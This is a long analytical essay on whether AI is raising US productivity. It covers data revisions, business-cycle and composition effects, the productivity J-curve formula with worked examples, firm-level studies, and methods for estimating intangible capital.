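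Labour productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s but no faster than its average since 1947. Matthew Klein, who writes The Overshoot, calculates that recent growth is only slightly above the 2004–2019 trend. That period starts during the previous boom, and the improvement looks larger if the baseline starts in 2007, after the boom had ended.

The last and weakest figure, 0.07%, comes from the San Francisco Fed, whose economists adjust TFP for utilisation, meaning how hard firms work their staff and equipment. A factory that runs an extra shift to meet a rush of orders gets more from the same machines without any new technology, and the adjustment removes that gain. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports the figure from the 4 June 2026 version of the data. Output per hour rose 2.9% over the same four quarters.

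A single year of TFP growth is no more precise than a year of labour productivity growth. If its quarterly spread is also about 2 points, growth of 0.07% is within two standard errors of a trend of nearly 2%. The figure is a reason to doubt that a technology boom has begun, but it doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because an effect of 0.3 points a year would be too small to detect in one year of data.

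### Revisions and data vintages

All these readings can change after publication, because output per hour is calculated from nominal spending, prices and hours worked, and statisticians revise all three as fuller records arrive. Errors in prices are especially important when inflation is high. In the second quarter of 2026 the price of non-farm output rose at an annual rate of 7.4%, so a 10% error in that figure would change productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points.

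Recent quarters show how large the changes can be.

| Quarter | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% (January 2026) | 5.2% (September 2026) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% (March 2026) | 1.6% (September 2026) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% (September 2026) | 2.1% (November 2026) |

The last revision appears in *美国第三季度非农企业每小时产出按年率增3.6%，创一年来最快增速* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The 3.6% figure for third-quarter growth in US nonfarm output per hour may also be revised, because the government has since raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

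Revisions to annual growth matter more because analysts use annual growth to smooth out quarterly swings. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown 1.9% over the year to the third quarter of 2025. By September it had revised that figure to 2.5%. In the simplified calculation above, which starts from a 40% chance of high growth, using the first estimate lowers that chance to 30%, while using the revised estimate instead raises it to 55%.

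The same thing happened to Kahn and Rich's model. In August 2024 it still placed the economy in the low-growth state. A month later the government revised its accounts from 2018 onward, which added 0.21 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 2019 and even more to wage and consumption growth. With the revised data and one more quarter, the model's probability of high growth rose to 41%. Early claims about AI could be undercut by revisions in the same way. In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025 and that AI was entering a "harvest phase". The official figure for 2025 is now 2.1%.

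Changing the data source can alter productivity figures as much as new data can. In November 2026 Britain's Office for National Statistics adopted a new standard measure of hours worked. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, explain that the old household survey recorded more hours and that the new method shows faster productivity growth. British output per hour rose 2.5% over the year to the third quarter. Anyone who compared that figure with growth from the old series could mistake the effect of a better count of hours for an effect of AI.

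Anyone estimating diffusion should therefore record the date of every figure, compare only figures from the same vintage, and redo old calculations when the data are revised. ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive of past versions of economic data, lets them rerun a test with the data available on a given day and check whether a method that finds the 1997 speed-up in today's revised data would also have found it in 1997.

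### The business cycle, the workforce and investment

Even if productivity growth still looks faster after the data are revised, the increase may have causes other than AI. The timing suggests that AI is not the only cause. Syverson notes that the acceleration began in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small, ChatGPT had not yet been released, and the pandemic had just raised job-switching and the number of new businesses.

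The business cycle is another possible explanation. In a slump, firms often keep staff they don't need because rehiring is expensive, so output per hour falls. When they later let surplus staff go or grow without hiring, output per hour rises again without any new technology. The economist Philip Luck argues that this explains most of the recent gain in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. Output has grown at about its 2013–2019 pace, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 points a year.

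Luck compared industries and found that hours growth slowed most after 2022 in those that had held on to the most workers through 2021. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries had this slowdown or which had faster productivity growth through 2024.

This is good evidence about the early part of the acceleration, but it ends before most of the growth in AI use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' November 2026 *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* extends the industry data to 2025, so economists can repeat the test with another year. The explanation also implies that gains should fade once firms have no surplus staff left. But four years after the acceleration began, productivity was still growing at 2.1% and total hours were rising slightly, so surplus staff are unlikely to explain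 all of the acceleration.

Changes in who is working can also raise average output per hour when nobody has become more productive. In an economy where 80 hours of office work produce $75 each and 20 hours of restaurant work produce $25 each, the average is $65 an hour. If restaurant hours fall by half, the average rises to about $69, an increase of nearly 7%. Something similar happened in 2020, and Syverson attributes the jump and fall in productivity during the pandemic mostly to such shifts and to changes in utilisation. Growth accounts that track workers' education and experience remove part of this effect from TFP, but output per hour includes all of it.

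An investment boom also raises labour productivity, because it gives each worker more capital. San Francisco Fed economists think this may be why labour productivity has outpaced TFP since 2022, as it did from 1996, and they point to spending on AI and data centres.

Luck found that growth in capital input had slowed. Capital per hour could still rise without a boom in total investment, because growth in hours slowed even more. The gap between labour productivity and TFP is therefore weak evidence that AI investment is paying off. It could reflect firms hiring few people while their stock of equipment kept growing at a moderate pace.

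New capital can also make TFP look worse for a time. Growth accounts generally credit a data centre with a normal return once it is part of the capital stock, even if half its servers are idle. The idle servers then add to measured input but not to output, which lowers measured TFP.

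## Correcting productivity for uncounted investment: the J-curve

Complementary investment also lowers measured TFP at first, because statisticians count the labour that goes into training, reorganisation and new processes, but mostly not the asset it creates. Syverson gives an example for the Economic Innovation Group. If a company pays employees to put up an office building, the building counts as output. If it pays the same employees to redesign the organisation around AI, their work counts as a cost and adds nothing to output, although the company may benefit from it for years.

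Later the error reverses. The redesigned organisation helps to produce goods that statisticians count, but they don't count it as an input, so its contribution looks like TFP growth. Measured growth is therefore too low at first and too high afterwards, which is the productivity J-curve. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) derives a formula for the size of the error.

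### The formula

Rearranged to give TFP growth, the growth-accounting equation is

g_A = g_Y − s_K g_K − s_L g_L

Y is measured output, K measured capital, L labour and A measured TFP. Each g is the growth rate of the quantity in its subscript, and s_K and s_L are the shares of Y that capital and labour earn.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add the missing output and the missing input. True output is Y + φI, where I is uncounted intangible investment and φ is its price relative to other output. Production also uses a stock of intangible capital, U, whose earnings are a share s_U of measured output. True TFP, written A*, then grows at

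g_A* = (1 − η)(g_Y − s_K g_K − s_L g_L − s_U g_U) + η g_I

Here η is φI / (Y + φI), the share of true output that goes uncounted. The first three terms in the bracket are measured TFP growth, so subtracting this equation from the first one leaves

g_A − g_A* = (1 − η) s_U g_U − η (g_I − g_A)

The part with g_U is the missing-capital error, which makes measured growth too high while the stock of intangible capital is growing. The part with g_I is the missing-investment error, which makes measured growth too low when uncounted investment grows faster than measured TFP.

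When a technology is new, uncounted investment starts from almost nothing and grows very fast, while the stock of intangible capital is too small to earn much, so the missing-investment error is larger than the missing-capital error. Years later the stock is large and investment grows more slowly, so the missing-capital error becomes larger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the algebra alone does not guarantee this order. The order is still likely, because firms have to build intangible capital before they can use it.

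The formula also assumes competitive markets, in which each input earns what it contributes. If a few companies earn monopoly profits, the shares are less reliable.

### An early year and a late year

Suppose that in an early year measured output rises by 2%, from 100 to 102, and measured inputs contribute 1 point of that growth, so measured TFP growth is 1%. Over the same year, uncounted investment rises from 1% to 2% of measured output, or from 1 to about 2. True output, which includes this investment, rises from 101 to about 104, or about 3%. The inputs still contribute about 1 point, so true TFP growth is about 2%, twice the measured rate.

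Suppose that in a late year measured output rises by 3% and measured inputs again contribute 1 point, so measured TFP growth is 2%. Intangible capital now earns 5% of output and grows by 10%, so it contributes half a point (5% × 10%), which is the return on earlier uncounted investment. True TFP growth is about 1.5%, as long as uncounted investment is growing no faster than measured output.

An invented ten-year example shows how the two errors combine. Uncounted investment rises by 1% of output a year for five years and then stays at 5%. Intangible capital earns 20% of its value each year, half of which covers the 10% it loses to depreciation. The errors are in percentage points of TFP growth, except in the last column, which is cumulative.

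| Year | Uncounted investment (% of output) | Missing-investment error | Missing-capital error | Error in TFP growth | Error in TFP level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.0 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −3.2 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −2.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Measured growth is too low only while uncounted investment is rising. In year 6 firms still spend 5% of output on it, but that spending has stopped growing, so the error from leaving it out disappears. If the spending had kept rising by 1% of output a year, measured growth would have stayed too low until year 8 and would then have exceeded true growth only slightly.

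The level of measured TFP stays too low for longer than its growth rate does, until year 10 in the example. This matters for the realised share because the effect so far, E(t), is a level. An estimate of E(t) from productivity statistics can still be too low several years after measured growth has started to overstate true growth.

Computer hardware seems to have reached the stage of the J-curve where measured productivity growth is too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that each dollar of hardware comes with nine dollars of uncounted capital. On that assumption, measured TFP growth was about 0.3 percentage points too high at the end of their data, because hardware investment had slowed, but the measured level of TFP was still 3.2% too low at the end of 2016.

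### How much the dip can hide

Because the dip depends on growth in uncounted investment, we can calculate how much investment a given dip requires. Workers' reports imply that AI has been adding about 0.3% a year to American output. To hide that entire gain for four years, uncounted spending on AI would have to rise by 0.3% of output every year, reaching 1.2%, even before the missing-capital error offsets some of the dip.

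If the spending were entirely staff time, it would take up about 1.8% of all work hours, since labour accounts for two thirds of costs. That averages 43 minutes of a 40-hour week across all workers in the country, including those who never use AI. This is not impossible, particularly if workers use some of the hours that AI saves them to learn the tools and rearrange their work. Researchers could ask about this directly in surveys of time saved.

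Brynjolfsson and colleagues did a similar calculation for 2017. American GDP growth had slowed by 0.55 percentage points from its pace before the 2008 recession, a loss of $107 billion in 2017. Companies' measurable investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion, so uncounted investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times as large to account for the gap. They call this plausible, because earlier research had found even higher ratios for computers. But $107 billion of new uncounted investment would explain only one year of slower growth. To explain an eight-year slowdown, uncounted investment would have had to rise by a similar amount every year.

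### When the errors cancel

The formula assumes that statisticians know what measured capital earns. In practice they usually subtract labour's share of output from 1 and credit the rest to measured capital. Some of that income belongs to intangible capital, so measured capital gets credit for part of its contribution. The error becomes

g_A − g_A* = (1 − η) s_U (g_U − g_K) − η (g_I − g_K − g_A)

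Now only differences in growth rates matter, so if measured capital grows by 3% in the late year, the missing-capital error is 0.35 points (5% × 7%) instead of 0.5.

If intangible capital, uncounted investment and measured capital all grow at the same rate, the errors cancel almost completely. The remaining error is η × g_A, or 0.02 percentage points if uncounted investment (η) is 2% of output and measured TFP growth (g_A) is 1%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat standard growth accounting as correct in this case.

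The errors come close to canceling for research and development, because companies have invested in it at a fairly steady rate for decades. Counting the intangible capital that goes with it lowers the 2017 level of TFP by only 1.6%. But software investment usually grew much faster than other investment, and measured TFP growth was still about 0.3 percentage points too low at the end of 2016, again assuming nine uncounted dollars for every counted one. AI is much newer than either, and spending on it is growing much faster than the rest of the capital stock, so the errors from uncounted AI investment are unlikely to cancel soon.

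### Early or never

The J-curve gives the direction of the error at each stage but not when it reverses, which depends on how long firms keep increasing their uncounted investment. Nobody knows that in advance, so widespread use and weak productivity could indicate either an early stage of diffusion or a technology that will never have much effect.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) gives four possible explanations for weak productivity. One is "false hopes", meaning that the technology will disappoint, as nuclear power did by never becoming too cheap to meter. The others are mismeasurement, gains that go to a few firms and provoke wasteful competition, and the time it takes to reorganise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the last, but acknowledge that false hopes would show up only later, if productivity growth failed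 to recover.

Syverson estimates that the understatement can last well over a decade, and concludes that even persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI has no effect. This conclusion follows from the theory but makes it hard to refute. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain a weak year should be able to say what evidence would count against that explanation.

The clearest evidence would come after complementary spending levels off. If the spending created useful assets, measured TFP growth should then rise, as it does in year 6 of the example. If measured growth stays weak for several years, the spending bought little of lasting value. The level of spending alone can't show which is true, because a consultancy bill for a failed pilot looks the same in the accounts as one for a successful redesign. If complementary spending never rose much, the J-curve does not explain the weak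 productivity.

Economists can also compare firms by how long they have used the technology, without waiting for its effects to appear across the whole economy. If AI is at an early stage, firms that adopted it in 2023 and reorganised should pull ahead of those that adopted it in 2026, and their lead should grow with time. If AI will never have much effect, the earliest adopters should show no lasting advantage. The comparison has to include firms that closed or abandoned the technology, because leaving them out makes early adopters look better than they were.

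The J-curve did not explain the slowdown in American productivity growth when Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected for uncounted investment in computers and software. Measured TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. Their correction made the 2017 level of TFP 15.9% higher than the official one, but it raised growth before 2004 by more than growth afterwards, which widened the slowdown from 1.23 to 1.49 percentage points. The correction assumes that each dollar of counted investment came with the same amount of uncounted investment throughout.

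### Evidence from firms

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a productivity dip among American manufacturers that used AI. They worked with the Census Bureau to survey firms' AI use in 2017 and 2021 and linked the answers to nearly a decade of records on the firms' performance. After controlling for many other characteristics, they found that TFP was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation of additional AI use.

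That comparison could mislead if either struggling or well-run plants are more likely to try AI. McElheran and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, which uses only the differences in AI use that come from an outside factor, and estimated a loss of about 44%. This estimate applies to businesses whose decision to adopt depended on that factor, and McElheran and colleagues do not consider it representative of firms that would have adopted anyway.

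Adopters that survived grew faster later. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in the sector as a whole fell by 1.5%. McElheran and colleagues cannot tell when the gains overtake the losses, because they do not know what year each firm adopted AI and their performance data end in 2022. The study covers AI in factories, almost entirely before ChatGPT, so its results may not apply to office workers using chatbots.

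Part of the early loss was real. Plants that used AI built up more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants dropped useful management practices, which accounts for about half of their TFP loss. The J-curve formula treats the whole dip as uncounted output. That is reasonable when a plant produces less because its workers are learning a system that will raise output later. But output lost because a plant abandoned a good practice doesn't create an asset, and counting it as investment would overstate true TFP.

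In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the profits of large listed companies. They used a language model to score 510 American firms from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (deep integration), based on what the firms wrote about AI in their annual reports between 2016 and 2025. They then compared each firm with itself over time. Profit margins, which averaged 12%, were 1 to 3 percentage points lower among firms exploring or piloting AI than among firms that did not use it, and about 6 points higher among deep adopters.

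The evidence for the dip is weaker than the evidence for the gain among deep adopters. The dip appears only outside the technology sector, and it is no longer statistically significant when firms are compared within the same sector and year. The gain outside technology, however, is based on only about 19 firms. Yu and colleagues also stress that they have not shown cause and effect, since profitable firms can afford more AI.

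Yu and colleagues report no meaningful productivity gains from AI, measured by revenue per employee. Compared with non-users, revenue per employee was 4% to 5% lower at firms that were exploring or piloting AI, and not clearly different at firms that had gone further. This looks like the initial dip of a J-curve without the later gains. However, revenue per employee is a crude measure of productivity, and it can fall because a growing firm hires ahead of its sales.

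Capital spending did not vary with AI adoption either, except at a few technology giants. Most firms rent AI as a service and record the fees, and the cost of the engineers who install it, as operating expenses. This supports the premise of the J-curve, because any lasting assets these firms are building would mostly not appear as investment in their accounts.

### The dispute over a harvest phase

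Firms disagree about whether AI has paid off, and economists disagree about where the country as a whole stands on the J-curve. The best-known claim came in February 2026, when Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes the calculation behind it. The government had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters estimated fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%. Strong output growth with fewer new workers than first estimated implies higher productivity growth. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of 1.4% over the previous decade.

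Brynjolfsson cautioned that several more periods of strong growth were needed to confirm a trend. He also observed that many businesses still made minimal use of AI, while a small group of power users automated whole processes. Any payoff from earlier investment in AI was therefore coming from few firms.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of Apollo Global Management, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation. He wrote that there might be a J-curve effect for AI, then added "Maybe not". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* also objected that national data can show at best that productivity and AI use rose together, and that GDP may have grown because companies were building data centres rather than because anyone was working more productively with AI.

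The Decoder also pointed out that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses introduce AI and would benefit if more of them believed the gains had arrived. He also co-authored the J-curve formula and the manufacturing study, so he has a scholarly stake in the pattern as well as a commercial one. Neither stake makes the claim wrong, and anyone can check the public data it rests on.

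A stronger objection follows from the formula. In a harvest phase, uncounted capital adds to output without appearing among the inputs, so measured TFP should grow faster. Brynjolfsson's evidence was about labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more measured capital. But TFP grew only 0.8% in 2025. About two thirds of the firms using AI last winter had changed nothing about the business to use it, so they had built little intangible capital to draw on.

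Later data weakened the claim. The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.1%, which removes about half of the acceleration that Brynjolfsson described. The remaining 0.7 points is less than one standard error for a single year of growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for the year to the third quarter of 2026 is also 2.1%. This steady pace gives Brynjolfsson some support, but growth has not increased as it should when earlier uncounted investment starts to raise measured output.

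Other economists changed their minds or placed the country elsewhere on the curve. Imas, who had seen no effect of AI in the national figures, began to see signs of one in March 2026 after a large upward revision. The government has since sharply lowered its estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2025. In May, San Francisco Fed researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) suggested that the country might be in the early stages of a boom that would become clear only in retrospect, as in the mid-1990s. A Federal Reserve (2026) note in July reported that financial markets react strongly to news about AI, but that data on output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation.

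Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on national productivity growth still appears small and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI, but they expect large and lasting effects eventually. Syverson, who helped derive the J-curve, wrote in August 2026 that it was too early to say with much precision where AI was on it.

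## Estimating the stock of intangible capital

Correcting productivity for the J-curve requires knowing how much firms invest each year in assets that accountants book as running costs, and how large a stock those investments have built up. Official statistics contain neither figure, so economists estimate them from firms' spending, firms' market value, or the jobs that create the assets.

### Adding up spending

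In *Intangible Capital and Economic Growth*, Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2006) treat any spending as investment if it uses resources now to raise consumption later, so a training course counts as investment just as a machine does. They sort intangible assets into three groups and assume each asset loses a fixed share of its value every year.

| Group | Asset | Counted in GDP today | Value lost each year |
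|---|---|---|---|
| Digitised information | Software and databases | Yes | 33% |
| Innovative property | Research and development | Yes | 20% |
| Innovative property | Films, books and other originals | Yes | 20% |
| Innovative property | Designs and new financial products | No | 20% |
| Economic competencies | Brands and market research | No | 60% |
| Economic competencies | Training and organisation | No | 40% |

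Only spending with a lasting effect counts toward the stock of intangible capital. Corrado and colleagues include about 60% of advertising, because the rest, such as an advertisement for this week's sale, has no effect beyond a year.

Firms create much of their intangible capital in-house, so no invoices record its cost. Researchers estimate that cost from the pay of the people who do the work. Luiss Business School's *Quarterly estimates of intangible investments* (2024) assumes that managers spend 20% of their time building organisational capital, marketing professionals spend half of theirs on brands, and engineers spend a quarter of theirs on design. It then adds an allowance for costs other than pay.

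The perpetual inventory formula turns yearly investment into a stock:

R(t) = N(t) + (1 − δ) × R(t − 1)

R is the stock, N is the year's investment adjusted for inflation, and δ is the share of the stock's value lost each year. Suppose a company pays its managers $10 million a year, of which 20% counts as investment in the organisation. It also hires consultants to redesign its processes, and their fees count in full. With δ at 40%, the stock grows as follows (in millions of dollars).

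| Year | Managers' time | Consultants | Investment | Left from earlier years | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6.1 | 11.1 |

If the company keeps investing $5 million a year, the stock levels off at $12.5 million, at which point new investment only replaces what is lost. GDP includes none of this spending as investment.

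The example starts from zero, although a real company would already have some organisational capital. Leaving this out matters little after a few years, because at 40% depreciation only 8% of the initial stock would remain after five years. The depreciation rate matters much more. At 20%, the stock would be $15.5 million in year 5 and would eventually reach $25 million. Corrado and colleagues had little evidence on how long reorganisation lasts, so they set its depreciation rate at the average of the rates for brands and research.

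They estimate that American statistics left out as much as $800 billion of intangible business investment in 2003 and a stock of intangible capital worth more than $3 trillion. Including this investment raised measured business output by 12% in 2000–2003, compared with about 5% fifty years earlier. It also made measured output per hour grow about 20% faster in 1973–1995 and 11% faster in 1995–2003. Part of the missing investment was scientific research, which GDP now includes.

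WIPO's *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026) applies the same framework to 29 economies. The United States invested 15.6% of GDP in intangible assets in 2025 and 10.3% in physical assets. Across the 29 economies, official statistics miss about 62% of intangible investment. Organisational capital is the largest type, at over 30% of the total and 35.1% in the United States. The 2025 figures came out in July 2026, which is quick for data of this kind.

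Because these estimates use fixed time shares, they are slow to reflect a new technology. If managers began to spend 30% of their time reorganising work around AI, the estimate would still be based on 20%, and it would rise only if firms employed more managers or paid them more. Labour-force data for the latest European quarters also arrived late, so the 2024 Luiss report extended its series for in-house work using the sales of consultancies and agencies. Those sales would be a misleading guide to in-house work if firms began to use AI for work they had previously bought from consultants.

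### Working back from market value

Spending data measure what an asset cost, even if it turned out to be worthless, but share prices offer a way to measure its value. Tobin's q is a firm's market value divided by the replacement cost of its measured assets. The economist Robert Hall argued in 2001 that when q is above 1, the excess market value is the value of intangible assets that the balance sheet omits. By this reasoning, if a company's measured assets are machines worth $60 million and research worth $40 million, and investors value the company at $140 million, its q is 1.4 and its omitted assets are worth $40 million.

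*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence for the argument from a study of Japanese information technology firms. Their q was above 1 when calculated from physical assets alone, and adding estimates of their intangible assets brought it closer to 1.

One company's q cannot show which measured assets the uncounted ones accompany, but a regression across many companies can:

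market value = β₀ + β₁ × total assets + β₂ × research stock + error

If research came with no uncounted assets, a dollar of it would add a dollar to market value and β₂ would be 1. A coefficient of 2 means each counted dollar of research comes with a dollar of uncounted assets, such as staff training in how to use the results. The economist wants to measure this influence of the missing variable on the coefficient, which statisticians normally try to remove.

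Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran this regression on about 267,000 yearly observations of listed American companies from 1962 to 2017. The coefficient on total assets was almost exactly 1 throughout. The coefficient on research depended on which firms they compared and whether they included a stock built from overheads, which cover much spending on marketing and administration.

| Comparison | Coefficient on research | With overheads included |
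|---|---|---|
| All firms | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Firms in the same industry and year | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| The same firm over time | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The coefficient of 2 is a round number from the middle of a range in which the uncounted amount per dollar of research runs from 50 cents to $1.80. The coefficient also varied a lot from year to year, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used yearly values to adjust TFP.

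They had no comparable company data on computers and software, so they assumed a coefficient, or multiple, of 10, based on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang. In that study, a dollar of computer capital went with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4, so the data were consistent with anything from about $4 to $20.

On that assumption, American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the gap comes from software, which alone put TFP 12.4% above the official level by early 2017. At the end of the 1990s, the uncounted investment that accompanied software reduced measured growth by up to about 1.25 percentage points a year.

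Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation with multiples of 5, 3 and 2. The correction is roughly proportional to the number of uncounted dollars, so one can estimate the results for these multiples from those for a multiple of 10.

| Multiple | Uncounted dollars per counted dollar | Software: TFP above official level | Hardware: TFP above official level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 12.4% | 3.2% |
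| 5 | 4 | about 6% | about 1.5% |
| 3 | 2 | about 3% | about 0.7% |
| 2 | 1 | about 1.5% | about 0.4% |

The spending estimates suggest that 10 is too high. WIPO estimates that in 2023 software and databases made up 17.3% of American intangible investment and organisational capital 35.1%, about two dollars for every dollar of software. If all of that organisational spending had accompanied software, the multiple would be 3. Including brands, designs and training would raise it to at most 4.5. A multiple between 3 and 4.5 would put the software correction at about 3% to 5%.

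The two methods measure slightly different things. Market value can include output that a firm gave up while its staff learned a new system, which spending records omit. The spending estimates also leave out most of the time that non-managers put into reorganisation. The true multiple could therefore be above 4.5, but a multiple of 10 would mean the spending method misses most of the investment.

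### Five countries compared

Bounfour and colleagues applied the market-value method to listed firms in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2006 to 2020. They related each firm's value, including its debt, to its stocks of buildings, machinery, research and software in the previous year. A second version added organisational capital. Valuable firms can afford to invest more, so the researchers also used a technique that relies on older values of each asset to limit the effect of firm value on investment.

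They had to estimate two of the stocks. For software, they multiplied each firm's assets by the average share of software in its industry's assets, then added an allowance for software subscriptions based on a Japanese survey. For organisational capital, they treated 27% of overheads as investment and assumed that the stock loses 40% of its value a year.

Software made a large difference only in the United States, where official figures understated TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year. Adding research and organisational capital raised the maximum understatement to 1.6 points, in 2019. Research alone never accounted for more than 0.4 points. In Germany and the United Kingdom the software effect stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period, and in France and Japan it was close to zero. Only British organisational capital produced something like a full J-curve, lowering measured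 growth by up to 0.8 points and then beginning to raise it after 2018.

Bounfour and colleagues conclude that European and Japanese firms rely on software that American firms develop, and that they have been reluctant to pay for large reorganisations. If so, the productivity gap between the United States and the other countries is wider than official figures show.

Bounfour and colleagues' treatment of low estimates weakens the comparison. Some coefficients for individual countries were below 1, which would mean that investors valued an asset at less than it cost. They regarded these as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries, but left high estimates unchanged. They report that setting the low ones to 1 instead does not change the conclusions. This choice does not affect the American estimates, but those depend on American share prices, which rose much faster than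 European ones during the 2010s.

### Monopoly profit and optimism in share prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume perfect competition and, on average, correct share prices. Without those assumptions, market value has more parts:

market value = counted assets + uncounted assets + expected monopoly profit + mispricing

Software costs almost nothing to copy, and customers often find it hard to switch, so successful software companies can charge far more than their costs. If the companies with the most software also earn the most monopoly profit, the coefficient on software will include that profit. An economist would then count output that nobody produced as investment, and corrected TFP would be too high. Bounfour and colleagues find a large software effect in the country with the most dominant software companies, and either uncounted investment or monopoly profit would produce that pattern.

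Investor optimism has an outsized effect on the estimate because uncounted assets are the difference between two larger numbers, market value and measured assets. The company with $100 million of measured assets and a market value of $140 million seemed to have $40 million of uncounted assets. If optimism alone raises its share price by 25%, its market value becomes $175 million and the estimate of its uncounted assets nearly doubles, to $75 million.

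During an AI boom, investors value AI companies largely for profits they expect many years from now, so an estimate of AI's intangible capital from 2026 share prices would include the market's forecast of AI's final effect. Using that estimate to judge how much of the effect has arrived would be circular. Averaging the coefficient over many years reduces the influence of any one boom, but it also makes the estimate slower to reflect current changes. When share prices are high, it is safer to treat a market-value estimate as an upper limit and compare it with spending.

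### Counting the jobs that build it

Job descriptions can be used to measure intangible capital without relying on share prices or fixed shares of working time. Babina, He and Jiang (2026) used them in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* to identify jobs that build organisational capital, which they define as lasting, firm-specific knowledge that people acquire by doing the work. An example would be a job that involves turning a company's pricing rules into a system for all its sales staff. They measured AI investment by the employment of people with AI skills, from machine learning to AI agents, at listed American firms over 15 years.

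AI investment was associated with faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the decade before. In *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*, Long (2026) reports on firms whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than average. Between 2018 and 2024, their sales per worker grew by 6.2 percentage points more and their TFP by 7.5 points more. Both differences are roughly one point a year.

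Babina and colleagues attribute the gain to organisational capital. In their study, 58% of AI jobs build it, compared with 31% of other jobs, and the gains came from the AI jobs that do. In a summary of the research for the University of Maryland, Babina adds that the gains built up over several years and were strongest at firms that started with little organisational capital.

The timing fits a J-curve, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that AI was less useful before 2018. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Babina and other colleagues, which inferred AI investment from the skills on employees' résumés between 2010 and 2018. Firms that invested in AI grew faster in those years, mainly by launching new products.

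Acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends, and industry and pandemic shocks do not explain the newer result. This makes it stronger than a plain correlation, but firms with good prospects may still hire more AI specialists. Like the comparisons between industries, it also omits gains that all firms share, so it does not give a national figure.

The study of S&P 500 annual reports by Yu and colleagues found no meaningful gain in revenue per employee from AI. The two studies' results probably differ because they measured different things. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that data on AI may capture invention or use, in-house or outsourced work, and real activity or investors' perceptions, and that the choice can change the conclusion. For example, counting AI specialists identifies firms that build their own systems but misses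 a firm that rents a chatbot and retrains its existing staff.

The job method does not yet produce a stock in dollars, but it could improve the spending method. The share of AI jobs that build organisational capital rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two thirds in 2024, while the share among other jobs stayed near a third. If researchers estimated time shares from job descriptions each year, they could replace the spending method's fixed 20% share for managers with one that changes as work changes.

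### AI's own intangible capital

WIPO's database does not list AI separately. WIPO judges that AI's largest effects are on organisational capital and research, but that most industries outside technology are still at an early stage of reorganising work around it. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence*, an OECD working paper, estimates AI investment in European Union countries by multiplying existing figures for spending on skills, research, data and equipment by the estimated share of each that relates to AI, based on patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics. The method counts the salaries of AI specialists and the cost of courses, but probably little of the time that an insurance manager spends redesigning claims handling.

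Intangible capital is harder to count when firms rent it. In the executive survey by Baslandze, McClure and colleagues, the typical firm added little capital when it adopted AI, which they interpret as a sign that firms mostly rent the intangible capital they need. A rented model is part of its developer's stock, so adding the fees to the user's investment would count the same asset twice. The user's own intangible capital is its staff training and redesigned work, which a survey of capital spending misses.

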